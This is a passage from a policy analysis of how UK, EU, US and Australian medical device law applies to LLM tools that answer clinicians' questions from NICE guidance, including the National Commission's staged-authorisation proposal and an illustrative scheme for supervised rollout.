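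The Royal College of Physicians made a similar argument in 2026, when the MHRA confirmed that many ambient scribes are not medical devices. The College objected that the decision left responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts, whereas a regulated framework would have shared it. It also warned that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them rather than how they work in practice.

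Many respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence were also unhappy with the current rules. The MHRA set up this independent group in September 2025 to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare, and the group had received 761 responses by February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient on safety and performance standards, and 61% disagreed that it is sufficient on clinical evidence.

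In its summary of the responses, the MHRA (2026) reports that 81% of patients and members of the public thought the safety standards insufficient, 46% of them strongly. At least 58% of every group it analysed, including industry, shared this view, although only 5% of industry respondents held it strongly.

The respondents chose to take part and could skip any question, so these percentages can't be used to estimate what share of British doctors or patients agree. Patients were the most critical group and raised the overall figure. Dissatisfaction was common even among respondents with opposing interests, but they did not necessarily want the same remedy. Some 77% of patients and the public thought the framework too loose to some degree, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive. Respondents could also call the rules insufficient for different reasons, such as a company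 finding them vague or a patient finding them lax.

No one asked the respondents whether a tool that answers questions from NICE guidance should be regulated as a medical device. In their foreword, the Commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, and deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, wrote that governance, oversight or training might deal with some of the concerns better than national regulation. The 73% figure is therefore good evidence of discontent, but it only weakly supports regulating the tool as a device.

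### When software is a device in UK law

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Whether the software contains an LLM makes no difference, and use in a hospital is not enough by itself to make it a device.

The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material. The MHRA's *Medical device stand-alone software including apps* (2022), its general guide for software makers, lists adverts, app store descriptions, landing pages and the company's social media as promotional material. A customer's testimonial also counts as a claim by the manufacturer if the company repeats it in its literature.

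In the same guide's passage on decision support, the MHRA considers software unlikely to be a device if it just reproduces a paper document, or if it explains options and leaves the professional to choose between them. Software is most likely to be a device if its maker intends it "to influence the actual treatment", for instance the dose, or if it results in a diagnosis. Decision support that uses automated reasoning, even a simple calculation, is usually a device.

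Software that exists only to provide reference information is exempt, on the grounds that the professional ultimately relies on their own knowledge. But the MHRA adds that software may be a device if it "interprets or interpolates data" and the professional does not review the raw data. It also observes that clinicians increasingly rely on the output of apps without reviewing the underlying data. Most of the argument about clinical information tools is about which of these two descriptions fits them.

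### Three versions of the tool

A supplier could build three different products from the same library of guidance. A passage finder displays the relevant recommendation word for word, as the University College London Hospitals chatbot does. A summariser writes a few sentences on what the guidance recommends. A dose adviser takes a patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine and gives a dose, such as "2.5 mg twice a day".

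The passage finder is almost certainly not a medical device. The MHRA repeated in July 2026 that software intended solely to reproduce a paper document in digital form has no medical purpose, however useful the document is to a clinician. The passage finder still chooses which passage to show, and the wrong choice can mislead, but the same is true of a search engine for guidelines or the index of a textbook.

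The dose adviser is a device because it influences treatment directly, and dose calculation is one of the MHRA's examples of automated reasoning. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 2*, on clinical calculators, a simple sum that the user can easily verify is unlikely to be a device. The formula for creatinine clearance needs just subtraction, multiplication and division, so a tool that only reported a clearance of 28 might not count as a device. It probably would if it also gave the dose of apixaban, because the MHRA says that calculators linked to specific drugs are likely to qualify "whatever the complexity".

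A check for itraconazole would lead to the same result. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled on intensive-care prescribing software in a case that the trade association Snitem and the manufacturer Philips France brought against the French government. It held that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. The MHRA's guide includes this ruling. The ruling covers only the function concerned, so a supplier could certify an interaction checker as a device without certifying the rest of its product.

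The dispute is about the summariser. Its supplier can argue that a summary of NICE's recommendations is reference information, which a GP reads and applies using their own knowledge, and that the links let the GP see the original. The opposing argument is that an LLM selects and rewords recommendations rather than reproducing the document, and omits what it classes as irrelevant, which may include the exception that matters. A GP who doesn't open the link sees only the summary. The MHRA also lists clinicians' guides to making healthcare decisions among its examples of software that usually counts as a device, and that description could fit the summariser quite well. Both readings are defensible, and the guidance does not settle which is right.

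In practice the summariser and the dose adviser may be the same product, because the GP decides what to type into the text box. A GP who types "What is the dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation?" is asking for a summary of guidance, but one who types "Woman, 78, 52 kg, creatinine 120, what dose of apixaban?" is asking for a recommendation about a patient, and an LLM will normally provide one unless its developers have stopped it. A supplier that wants to sell only a summariser has to make the software refuse or redirect questions about individual patients, which removes much of what makes the tool useful.

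### The nearest ruling

The MHRA has not published a decision on clinical information tools. Its closest guidance is *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which applies the law to nine hypothetical products that turn speech into text. The MHRA says the guidance is not a definitive statement of the law, but suppliers will use it to infer how the agency might treat their tools.

The MHRA does not class five of the nine products as devices, because they add nothing new to the clinician's decision. They transcribe a consultation, summarise it, arrange the information as structured data, suggest clinical codes for conditions that someone has named aloud, or draft a letter. The other four are devices. One offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses and treatments, another orders tests without asking a clinician, and a third suggests diagnoses from a patient's results while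 showing little or none of its reasoning. The fourth only summarises conversations, but its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment.

Most scribes escape regulation as medical devices because their summaries contain what the doctor and patient have just said. A clinical information tool cannot use this argument, because a clinician who asks it about apixaban wants information that was not in the conversation. Its supplier has to rely instead on the exception for reference information. The MHRA repeats that exception but warns that products meant to provide reference information or summarise content may become devices if their makers also intend them to give recommendations.

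The MHRA also puts more weight on a product's design than on its disclaimers. It accepts that misuse and unexpected outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose, but it expects manufacturers to build products that behave consistently with their stated purpose and to consider what a reasonable user would expect given how they present them. If a supplier's advertising shows a doctor typing in a patient's details, the supplier would find it hard to argue that a dose the tool gives in response is an unintended output.

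### What each class requires

Even if the tool is a medical device, it may not get the independent assessment that supporters of this view want. Great Britain sorts general medical devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk, and manufacturers assess Class I devices themselves.

Even in Class I, the manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, validate the software, and carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a documented review of clinical data on the device's safety and performance. It must address risks through design where it can, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. It must also register the product with the MHRA and monitor it on the market. The law requires manufacturers to design programmable devices to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance", which is awkward for an LLM because its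 answers vary. A supplier could argue that the dose is repeatable even if the wording varies, but would need test results to prove it. In Class I, nobody outside the company has to review those results before launch.

From Class IIa upwards, an approved body must certify the product. The body reviews the clinical evidence, risk management, labelling, instructions and quality system (the procedures a company follows to design, test, change and correct its products). It also audits the company after certification. This is a much stronger check, but it doesn't guarantee a clinical trial, because a clinical evaluation can draw on existing data, and the MHRA says only that some novel software may need its own clinical investigation.

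Class therefore matters as much as device status. Under the British rules, software is in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes giving decisive information for a diagnosis or claiming to support a clinician's diagnostic work. The rules have no equivalent for software that advises on treatment, and anything that no other rule covers is in Class I. On a plain reading, a tool that told the GP the woman probably had atrial fibrillation would need an approved body, while a tool that only set the dose of her anticoagulant would not.

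Many clinical information tools answer questions about both diagnosis and treatment, so the claims on a supplier's website can decide the tool's class. This may partly explain why, according to iatroX, it registered its own tool in Class I but Tandem put a comparable one in Class IIa. Another possible reason is that Great Britain still accepts devices certified under EU rules, which are stricter about software.

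The device classes still come from a 1993 EU directive that the EU itself has since replaced, but reform is under way. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the National Commission's conclusion that some self-declared Class I software may need more oversight than registration. The Commission also proposed updating the definition of a device. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). In its new strategy to 2030, the MHRA promises an adaptive framework for AI devices and wider recognition of approvals by trusted foreign regulators. Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) describes ministers' amendments to the Health Bill that would help to create a licensing regime for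 devices. Until new regulations take effect, a supplier can lawfully launch a Class I tool that no independent body has assessed.

### The European Union, the United States and Australia

Different rules would apply to the same three versions of the tool abroad. The table gives the most likely result for each, though a regulator could decide otherwise in a particular case.

| Version | Great Britain | EU and Northern Ireland | United States | Australia |
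|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage finder | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summariser | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not a device if the clinician can check its basis | If it makes recommendations, a device that may be exempt from registration |
| Dose adviser | Device, apparently Class I | Device, Class IIa or higher | May escape enforcement if only one dose is clinically appropriate | Device that may be exempt from registration |

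Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that advises on apixaban doses would therefore need independent certification, and an assessor might put it above IIa. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, which gives doctors there legal protection against unassessed dosing software. Doctors in Great Britain, which has no equivalent rule, lack this protection.

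The EU may soon loosen this rule. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation to put some software in lower classes. The AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need independent certification, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. As passed in 2024, it would have applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028, and its December proposal would remove most of these duties for medical devices. The requirement for a certificate under device law does not depend on either date.

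American law is more favourable to suppliers. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation of that change. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and clinical practice guidelines are an example given in the statute. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

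The FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it has not defined. The National Law Review reports that the agency also dropped time-critical decisions as a reason to treat software as a device. This second change matters for doctors with ten minutes per patient, because they are less likely to review the basis of an answer when they are in a hurry.

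The apixaban case shows why the undefined term matters. The American prescribing information has no creatinine clearance threshold like the UK's, so the labelled twice-daily dose for the same woman is 5 mg in the United States and 2.5 mg in Britain. A tool could meet the American condition by giving the one dose that American doctors consider appropriate, and still be dangerous in Britain. The two countries also treat interaction alerts differently. The CITI Program, an American training provider, lists them among the functions that typically fall outside the FDA's rules, while the MHRA treats a check on a patient's own medicines as a device function.

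*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) says that the FDA has softened its position but kept its overall approach. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) adds that the agency issued the revision without public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. It also notes that the revision never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance states how the agency will use its discretion, and a new commissioner could reverse it.

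Australia has a middle category for some decision support software, which its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, has exempted from registration since 2021. To qualify, the software must only provide or support recommendations to health professionals, must not process medical images or signals directly, and must not replace the professional's judgement. An exempt product is still a device, so its supplier must meet the basic safety and performance requirements and report adverse events. This would give the summariser a clearer regulatory status than it has in Britain, but supporters of this view would still lack the independent check they want, because nobody assesses an exempt product before launch.

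### Can suppliers choose their own regulation?

Critics say that a definition based on intended purpose lets a manufacturer decide whether the rules apply to it. The MHRA's guidance partly supports them. In it, the agency tells software makers that "simple changes to the description" can determine whether a product is a medical device. Two of the nine examples in the guidance are identical scribes, but only one is a device, because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes. That maker could avoid regulation by dropping those claims.

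A supplier can't avoid regulation by adding a disclaimer. The MHRA does not accept statements such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, and it says that the manufacturer's own view is not decisive. It also considers how the product works and how users perceive it. The supplier of the "generated insights" product warned users not to rely on it for diagnosis, but the MHRA still classed it as a device. The objection therefore applies to a supplier that makes modest claims for a powerful tool, but not to one that makes strong claims and then disclaims them. A supplier could honestly describe a summariser without giving it a medical purpose, but would struggle to do so for a tool that advises on doses.

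The difficulty gets worse as products gain features. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme tests regulation on real products. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on how new functions, links to other systems and everyday use can change a product's scope and class. One of the two products examined was TORTUS, an LLM scribe that its manufacturer had declared a Class I device. Manufacturers are supposed to reconsider a product's status with every change, but they also make that judgement themselves.

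### General-purpose models

ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot can both answer the apixaban question, even if their developers did not design them for it. The MHRA compares such cases to Microsoft Excel, which is not normally a medical device even when a hospital uses it, although a spreadsheet built in Excel for a specific clinical purpose can be. By the same logic, an agent that a trust builds on Copilot to answer dosing questions might be a device, even though Copilot itself is not. The trust would then be the manufacturer, but some requirements do not apply to devices that an institution makes for its own patients.

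This leaves device law weakest where use is most common. The chatbots that GPs find for themselves remain outside the rules as long as their developers make no medical claims. The rules do apply to a supplier that restricts its tool to NICE guidance, shows its sources and asks for the patient's weight, because it has designed the tool for clinical work. If certification makes that tool expensive or leads the supplier to withdraw it from the country, some of its users will go back to a general chatbot. techUK, which represents technology companies, has warned against classifying too much AI as medical devices and complained that the boundary with general-purpose AI is blurred.

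The argument is a reason not to rely on device law alone, but it does not justify leaving the dose adviser unassessed. Doctors can also find drug doses through a web search, yet the BNF still needs editors. A health service can require certified products for the uses it pays for and recommends, and deal with private chatbots through its rules for staff. Telling GPs to avoid ChatGPT would be harder to defend if the service offered them nothing better.

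### Approving a product that keeps changing

The objection to the NHS standards also applies to certification, because an assessor examines one version of a product, and the guidance and the LLM behind the tool can both change soon afterwards. Respondents to the call for evidence complained that the current framework suits static devices better than AI that keeps changing, and the MHRA reports strong agreement among them that one-off approval cannot establish performance and risk.

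Certification does allow for some change. Manufacturers must keep monitoring their devices, and an approved body has to agree to significant changes to a certified product. But it is hard to decide which changes are significant. Replacing the LLM surely counts as significant. Replacing NICE's 2014 guideline on atrial fibrillation with the 2021 version improves the tool, and waiting for an assessor to consider it would leave patients with the older advice. Yet the new text could also make retrieval worse for related questions. Treating every update as significant would make the tool out of date, but exempting all of them would let it change until it no longer matched the product that was certified.

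The FDA lets manufacturers seek approval in advance for a plan that sets out which changes they will make and how they will test each one. For a clinical information tool, such a plan could let the supplier add revised guidance at once if the tool still passed a fixed set of dosing questions, but require it to send any change of model back to the assessor. This keeps independent assessment and allows the product to improve. But it works only for changes the supplier can foresee and failures its tests can detect, and an assessor who approves the plan before launch has not yet seen what thousands of clinicians ask.

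## The view that authorisation should come in stages

Advocates of staged authorisation would let a few practices or hospitals use a new tool early, under supervision and for a narrow range of questions, because suppliers learn what clinicians will ask only once the tool is in use.

Supporters of staged authorisation start from the fact that a tool's safety depends on where people use it. Software that handles anticoagulant questions well in a GP practice could be dangerous on a kidney ward, where many patients are close to a dosing threshold and test results change daily.

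Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, chaired the National Commission's technology working group. Lawrence argued in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that regulators cannot "rely on a single point of approval" for generative AI, because its behaviour varies with circumstances and can change after deployment. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, reported in the same release that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in monitoring, but sees more live systems than most regulators do.

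Waiting does harm beyond leaving GPs to use private chatbots in the meantime. Doctors miss recommendations that a good tool would have found, and this is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report about it. Some of the evidence can also only come from use. A drug company can spend years on trials because the drug will be the same at the end of them, but an LLM would be out of date before a trial of that length finished.

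This is a good argument for collecting evidence after launch but a weaker one for asking less of a supplier before launch, because a tool that fails a bench test on apixaban doses should not be used in even one practice. The harm from delay also depends on how much the tool helps patients, which is harder to measure than how much time it saves.

### What the National Commission recommended

The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people over a year. Its remit covered accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern AI, as well as medical devices, but it could only advise. The Commission's chair and deputy chair, a hospital doctor and a GP, wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology "has to prove its worth", and that the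 system should keep out products that are unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready.

The best-known recommendation is that the MHRA introduce staged authorisations for new AI models. The MHRA compared these to the L-plates that British learner drivers display. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits until it had proved safe in real use. HTN adds that this would involve partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate "sufficient AI readiness", with extra risk controls and evidence-gathering to support full authorisation.

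The comparison with learner drivers also shows why a clinical information tool is hard to supervise. A learner must sit beside someone who has held a full licence for at least three years and can see a mistake as it happens. A GP who asks for a dose of apixaban because they don't know it cannot supervise the answer, so the scheme has to pay someone else to do it.

Staged authorisation also depends on reform of the device classes. The Commission found that manufacturers declare many AI products as Class I themselves, so understanding of the risks and benefits to patients is limited. A supplier that can register a dose adviser in Class I and launch it nationwide has no reason to volunteer for staged authorisation, which would add requirements beyond registration. Stages would be a shortcut only for products that would otherwise need a certificate. The Commission's first recommendation, on how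 to qualify and classify AI-enabled devices, therefore largely determines whether staged authorisation would affect these tools at all.

Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, quotes several other recommendations, including one that the MHRA "should consider a function-based approach" to regulating software because products are becoming more complex. This would suit a tool that both summarises guidelines and calculates doses. The summaries could have full authorisation while the dosing function still had only provisional authorisation, and the supplier would not have to split the tool into two products.

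The Commission wants manufacturers to be able to agree changes to a model with the MHRA in advance, much as the FDA already allows. It also recommended ways to identify AI devices in use, with version control. If a GP reports in March that a tool doubled a dose in January, investigators need to know which model produced the answer and which copy of the guidance it searched. Without that record, they cannot tell whether the supplier has already fixed the fault.

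The Commission also recommended that the UK's health departments develop an "AI readiness toolbox" to help healthcare providers assess themselves, put risk controls in place and set up governance. Providers would share their methods and in return get access to a collection of other organisations' practice. The Commission also proposed a shared-responsibility model, in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties, and contracts record the risk controls that buyer and seller have promised. The model was meant to keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

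For the apixaban question, a sensible division of responsibility would have the supplier answer for the kidney calculation, the trust for training and pharmacists' time, the GP for entering the right weight, and the MHRA for spotting a pattern of errors across sites. Each party might assume another has caught an error, so the contract would need to state who checks what.

The Commission also recommended fining manufacturers that break the law, letting the public search for safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, and taking a proportionate approach to telling patients when AI is used in their care.

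### What the government has accepted and what is in force

The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives initial priorities and next steps for each. Accepting a recommendation commits the government only to work on it, and some commitments are firmer than others. The Commission said the MHRA should introduce staged authorisation, whereas the government committed to "exploring" it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

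| Subject | Government's next step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Explore possible pathways | No pathway exists |
| Definition and classes of device | Consultation in 2027 | Suppliers can still declare Class I themselves |
| Planned changes to models | Draft MHRA guidance by December 2026 | Existing rules on significant changes apply |
| Monitoring after launch | Third phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock testing programme | Applications opened on 6 October |
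| Readiness, contracts, fines and transparency | Timetable in a roadmap by spring 2027 | Existing duties and powers apply |

Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that the spring 2027 roadmap will cover all 44 recommendations and set out who is responsible for each, and that regular progress updates will follow. Until the roadmap appears, nobody outside government can say when a clinical information tool might enter a first stage.

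The MHRA can issue guidance, run AI Airlock and help to write a toolbox under its present powers, although guidance on model changes can only explain how it will apply the current rules. New device classes, or a new kind of provisional authorisation, would require amendments to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which ministers can make through secondary legislation but must consult on first. The consultation on classes will not start until 2027, so new rules are unlikely to bind suppliers before 2028. Ministers' amendments to the Health Bill may provide another way to change the law. Parliament already provided for monetary penalties in the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021, so tougher fines may need less new law than a new route to market.

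Existing law offers a narrower form of supervised early use. In a clinical investigation, a manufacturer can study an uncertified device on patients after notifying the MHRA. This route suits a study with a fixed plan and an end date better than a product that gradually spreads through the health service.

The MHRA's strategy to 2030 promises a new Centre for AI and Digital Health. Newsroom America also reports regional partnerships with NHS London and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust, which might become early sites, though neither has a stated role in staged authorisation. The strategy's plan to recognise more foreign approvals could conflict with staged authorisation, because a supplier with FDA clearance may ask why it should start again at the first stage. For a tool that answers from NICE guidance, a good reason is that the labelled apixaban dose for the same woman can differ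 between the UK and the US.

### How a tool might pass through the stages

The stages below illustrate how the Commission's idea could apply to a clinical information tool. They are not an official proposal, and a regulator might reasonably choose different numbers. "Dangerous" here means that a patient could be seriously harmed if the GP followed the answer.

| Stage | Permitted questions | Sites | Supervision | Evidence needed to move up |
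|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What NICE recommends for five common conditions, with no patient details | 6 GP practices | A pharmacist checks every answer the same day | 3,000 checked answers, none of them dangerous |
| 2 | Also doses for adults with stable kidney function | 30 practices | A pharmacist checks each dose before the GP prescribes it, and a sample of other answers | 300 checked doses for each high-risk group of drugs, none dangerous, and a pass on an independent set of test questions |
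| 3 | Most NICE guidance, but not pregnancy, children's doses or rapidly changing kidney function | Any provider that an outside assessor finds ready | Regular samples, with more checks after a change of model | A year without a decline at any type of site, including at least one change of model |
| Full authorisation | The whole intended purpose | All providers | Normal monitoring | None, but the regulator can move the tool back down |

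In stage 1, a GP who asked about the 78-year-old woman would get a refusal and a link to the BNF. In stage 2, the tool would prompt the GP for her age, sex, weight and creatinine, and should give a dose of 2.5 mg twice a day. If it used her eGFR and gave 5 mg, the pharmacist could stop the error before she took a tablet. The regulator could then suspend the dosing function at all 30 practices and leave the summaries running.

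The figure of 3,000 comes from a standard rule in statistics. If reviewers check n answers and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3/n, provided the answers they checked are typical of future use. So if they find none in 3,000 answers, they can be that confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. If eight GPs in each of six practices each asked three questions a day, the tool would produce 3,000 answers in 21 working days. Checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or most of two pharmacists' time for a month.

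That is manageable, but an overall rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of question. If one question in 200 is about the dose of an anticoagulant, only about 15 of the 3,000 answers would cover it. Even if none of the 15 were dangerous, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%. The illustration therefore counts each high-risk group of drugs separately in stage 2. At the same rate of use, 30 practices would ask about four anticoagulant questions a day in total and take about four months to reach 300. If none of those 300 answers were dangerous, they would support a claim of less than one dangerous answer in 100.

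The same practices would need more than three years to support a claim that the error rate for anticoagulants is below one in 1,000. The supplier would probably have replaced the LLM several times by then, and the early answers would be weak evidence about the current product. Staged use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for and show what clinicians really ask. But it cannot by itself establish that dangerous errors are rare enough, so a supplier would still need a large set of test questions to rerun after every change.

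The evidence also has to come from the tool's answers before anyone corrects them. If pharmacists correct every wrong dose, the tool will have an excellent safety record because of their checks. A regulator who relied on that record to move the tool to a stage with less checking would remove the checks that were preventing harm.

Experience with medicines suggests that regulators find it easier to grant a provisional approval than to end one. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs early on preliminary evidence, provided that companies confirm the benefit later. Some companies took many years to complete the confirming trials, and in 2022 Congress let the FDA require that such trials be under way before approval. A practice that uses a tool every day will also be reluctant to lose it. Each stage could therefore have an expiry date, after which the tool would move down a stage unless its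 supplier had produced the required evidence. The supplier would then bear the consequences of any delay, which it is best placed to avoid.

### What the public research found

Some of the Commission's evidence on public opinion came from workshops that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, 78 people, broadly reflecting the UK population, took part online and in person in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Workshops of this kind give participants time to learn about a subject and discuss it before they reach a view. They are more useful for understanding people's reasons than for measuring how many people hold them, and a sample of 78 is too small to estimate percentages for the whole country.

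Workshop participants saw real potential for AI to improve care, but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), the Health Foundation's full account, combines the workshops with public polling. Its principles include that accuracy is the public's top priority, human oversight is a critical condition for using AI, regulation should match the risk, and AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

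Larger surveys have found similar views. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports on a survey of 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025. Among the public, 55% thought technology improves the quality of care. Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports that people were more wary of AI, with 38% expecting it to improve care and 19% expecting it to make care worse. Given illustrative trade-offs, people consistently chose safety, human oversight and strong regulation over speed or convenience. Only 49% would use a proposed AI feature in the NHS App for advice on non-urgent problems, and 32% would not, but that feature would advise patients directly rather than through a clinician.

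Advocates of staged authorisation can fairly claim support for its supervision and limits, but less for earlier access. If people rank accuracy above speed, they may object to a tool that enters practices before its accuracy is well established, even under close supervision. Or they may accept it once they hear that the alternative is a GP using ChatGPT. The published findings on general priorities do not show which is more likely, so a regulator designing a first stage would do well to ask the public to choose between the supervised tool and a GP using ChatGPT.

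### Do early patients carry the risk for everyone else?

Patients in the first practices would be exposed to the tool when it had the least evidence behind it, and later patients would benefit from what went wrong. Unlike a learner driver, who chooses to drive, a patient does not choose whether their GP consults a clinical information tool and may not know that it exists.

However, the first patients would also get the most protection. In the illustration, a pharmacist checks every dose in stage 2, which is more checking than most patients get today and far more than they get if their GP uses a private chatbot. Early patients could be safer than later ones if the pharmacist checks the dose before it is prescribed. But if the pharmacist reviews answers at the end of the day, the woman may already have taken her first 5 mg tablet. Whether an early stage is fair therefore depends heavily on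 when the check happens. Checking beforehand may be impossible for urgent questions, which is a good reason to leave them until a later stage.

Consent is harder to settle, partly because it is unclear whether staged authorisation counts as research. In the UK, a study that sets out to produce generalisable knowledge usually does, and research on patients normally needs ethical review. An organisation that only evaluates its own service does not need that review. Staged authorisation resembles both, because a practice would treat its patients in the ordinary way while collecting evidence for a national decision. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, reports that it asked the Commission for greater clarity about when AI-related activities constitute research (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). After the government's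 response, the Authority's chief executive, Matt Westmore, asked for regulation and research governance to remain "clear, proportionate and connected" (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

Asking each patient to sign a form before the GP types a question would use up much of the appointment. A notice in the waiting room would be easy, but few people would read it. A workable compromise for the early stages might be for the GP to mention the tool whenever its answer affects a treatment, and to let the patient ask for a decision made without it.

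### How many providers are ready?

When the Commission reported, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said that "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at the scale it now needs. Few GPs have had any training in generative AI, and a small practice may find it hard to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, so there is good reason to doubt that it does. Nobody can yet count the providers that are "AI-ready" because the term has not been defined.

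The first stage needs only six practices in the illustration, but later stages are harder to supervise. If 30,000 GPs each asked three questions a day, spending five minutes checking each answer would take 1,000 pharmacists, so supervision has to become lighter as the tool spreads. It would be lightest when the tool reached the practices with the fewest staff to notice a problem.

Well-prepared sites are also unrepresentative. Staff at a large teaching hospital with a digital team may type better questions, install updates promptly and have a pharmacist on every ward. Good results there are weak evidence that a tool will work well in a practice with four doctors, where patients may also differ in age, language or illness. The Commission's leaders wanted AI to narrow inequalities. Sending promising tools to the best-equipped places first could widen them, at least for a while, and other places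 would then receive the tools on evidence from different patients. A regulator could reduce both problems by paying for a pharmacist at a few ordinary practices and including those practices from the start.

The proposed toolbox would help providers judge their own readiness. Self-assessment is cheap, but a trust that wants early access to a popular tool has an incentive to judge itself leniently, just as a supplier does when it picks its own device class. Stage 3 of the illustration therefore includes an outside assessor. The Care Quality Commission already inspects these organisations and could take on the task, if it had inspectors who understood the technology.

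### Tools outside device law

The Commission described staged authorisation as a permission from the medical device regulator, so it would not cover the passage finder or ChatGPT, and perhaps not the summariser. The tighter the early limits, the more tempted a supplier would be to avoid months of restricted use by presenting its dose adviser as a reference library.

A clearer definition would help with the summariser, but no definition of a medical device is likely to include every general chatbot. Some of the Commission's other recommendations go beyond device law, calling for openness about "AI-enabled products" in patient care, not only devices, and for better governance by the organisations that use them.

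The health service could also create its own stages now, without waiting for the MHRA. A trust that buys a summariser can write the permitted topics and sites into its contract, and can make its clinical safety case under DCB0160 valid only for those uses. NHS England could do the same in a national contract, so that each trust would not have to set its own limits. Because the limits would be conditions of purchase, they could apply whatever the product's legal status. Use within them would also produce evidence that the MHRA could use later.

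A buyer's conditions bind only suppliers that want the NHS as a customer. iatroX offers its tool free to individual doctors, and when a GP signs up alone, there is no contract in which a trust could set limits. An employer can tell staff which tools they may use, but it would struggle to enforce this on a doctor's own phone. The approved tool therefore has to be useful from its early stages. If it refuses every question about a real patient in stage 1, many GPs will take those questions to a product that no one supervises.

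## The view that public bodies should control the guidance and the tool

The case for public control starts from NICE's copyright in its guidelines, which lets it decide who may feed them to an AI model and on what terms. A supplier that gives its tool free to individual doctors can avoid signing a contract with any trust, but it still needs the text of the guidance.

Clinicians act on a NICE recommendation because a committee has weighed the evidence, consulted on a draft and approved the wording. When an LLM rewrites the recommendation, the clinician still reads it as NICE's advice, although no committee has approved the new version. NICE writes "offer" when it is confident that a treatment helps most patients and "consider" when the benefit is less certain, but an LLM can easily swap one for the other. If the answer persuades clinicians because of NICE's authority, then NICE or the health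 service should have a say in how software produces it.

Another argument for public control is consistency. Different suppliers may interpret an ambiguous recommendation in different ways, and neighbouring practices using different tools would then treat the same patient differently, which national guidance is meant to prevent.

### Licensing, certifying or supplying

A public body could license the text of the guidance, certify the tools that use it, or supply a tool itself. NICE and the publishers of the BNF already license their text. Certification has some support, but the concern there is what chatbots tell the public, not tools for clinicians. In the Patient Information Forum's *Open letter*, 115 charities and other organisations ask for a recognised way to verify trusted sources of health information, and want AI systems to give priority to verified NHS and other accredited UK sources.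 Their scheme would verify sources but not the chatbots' answers.

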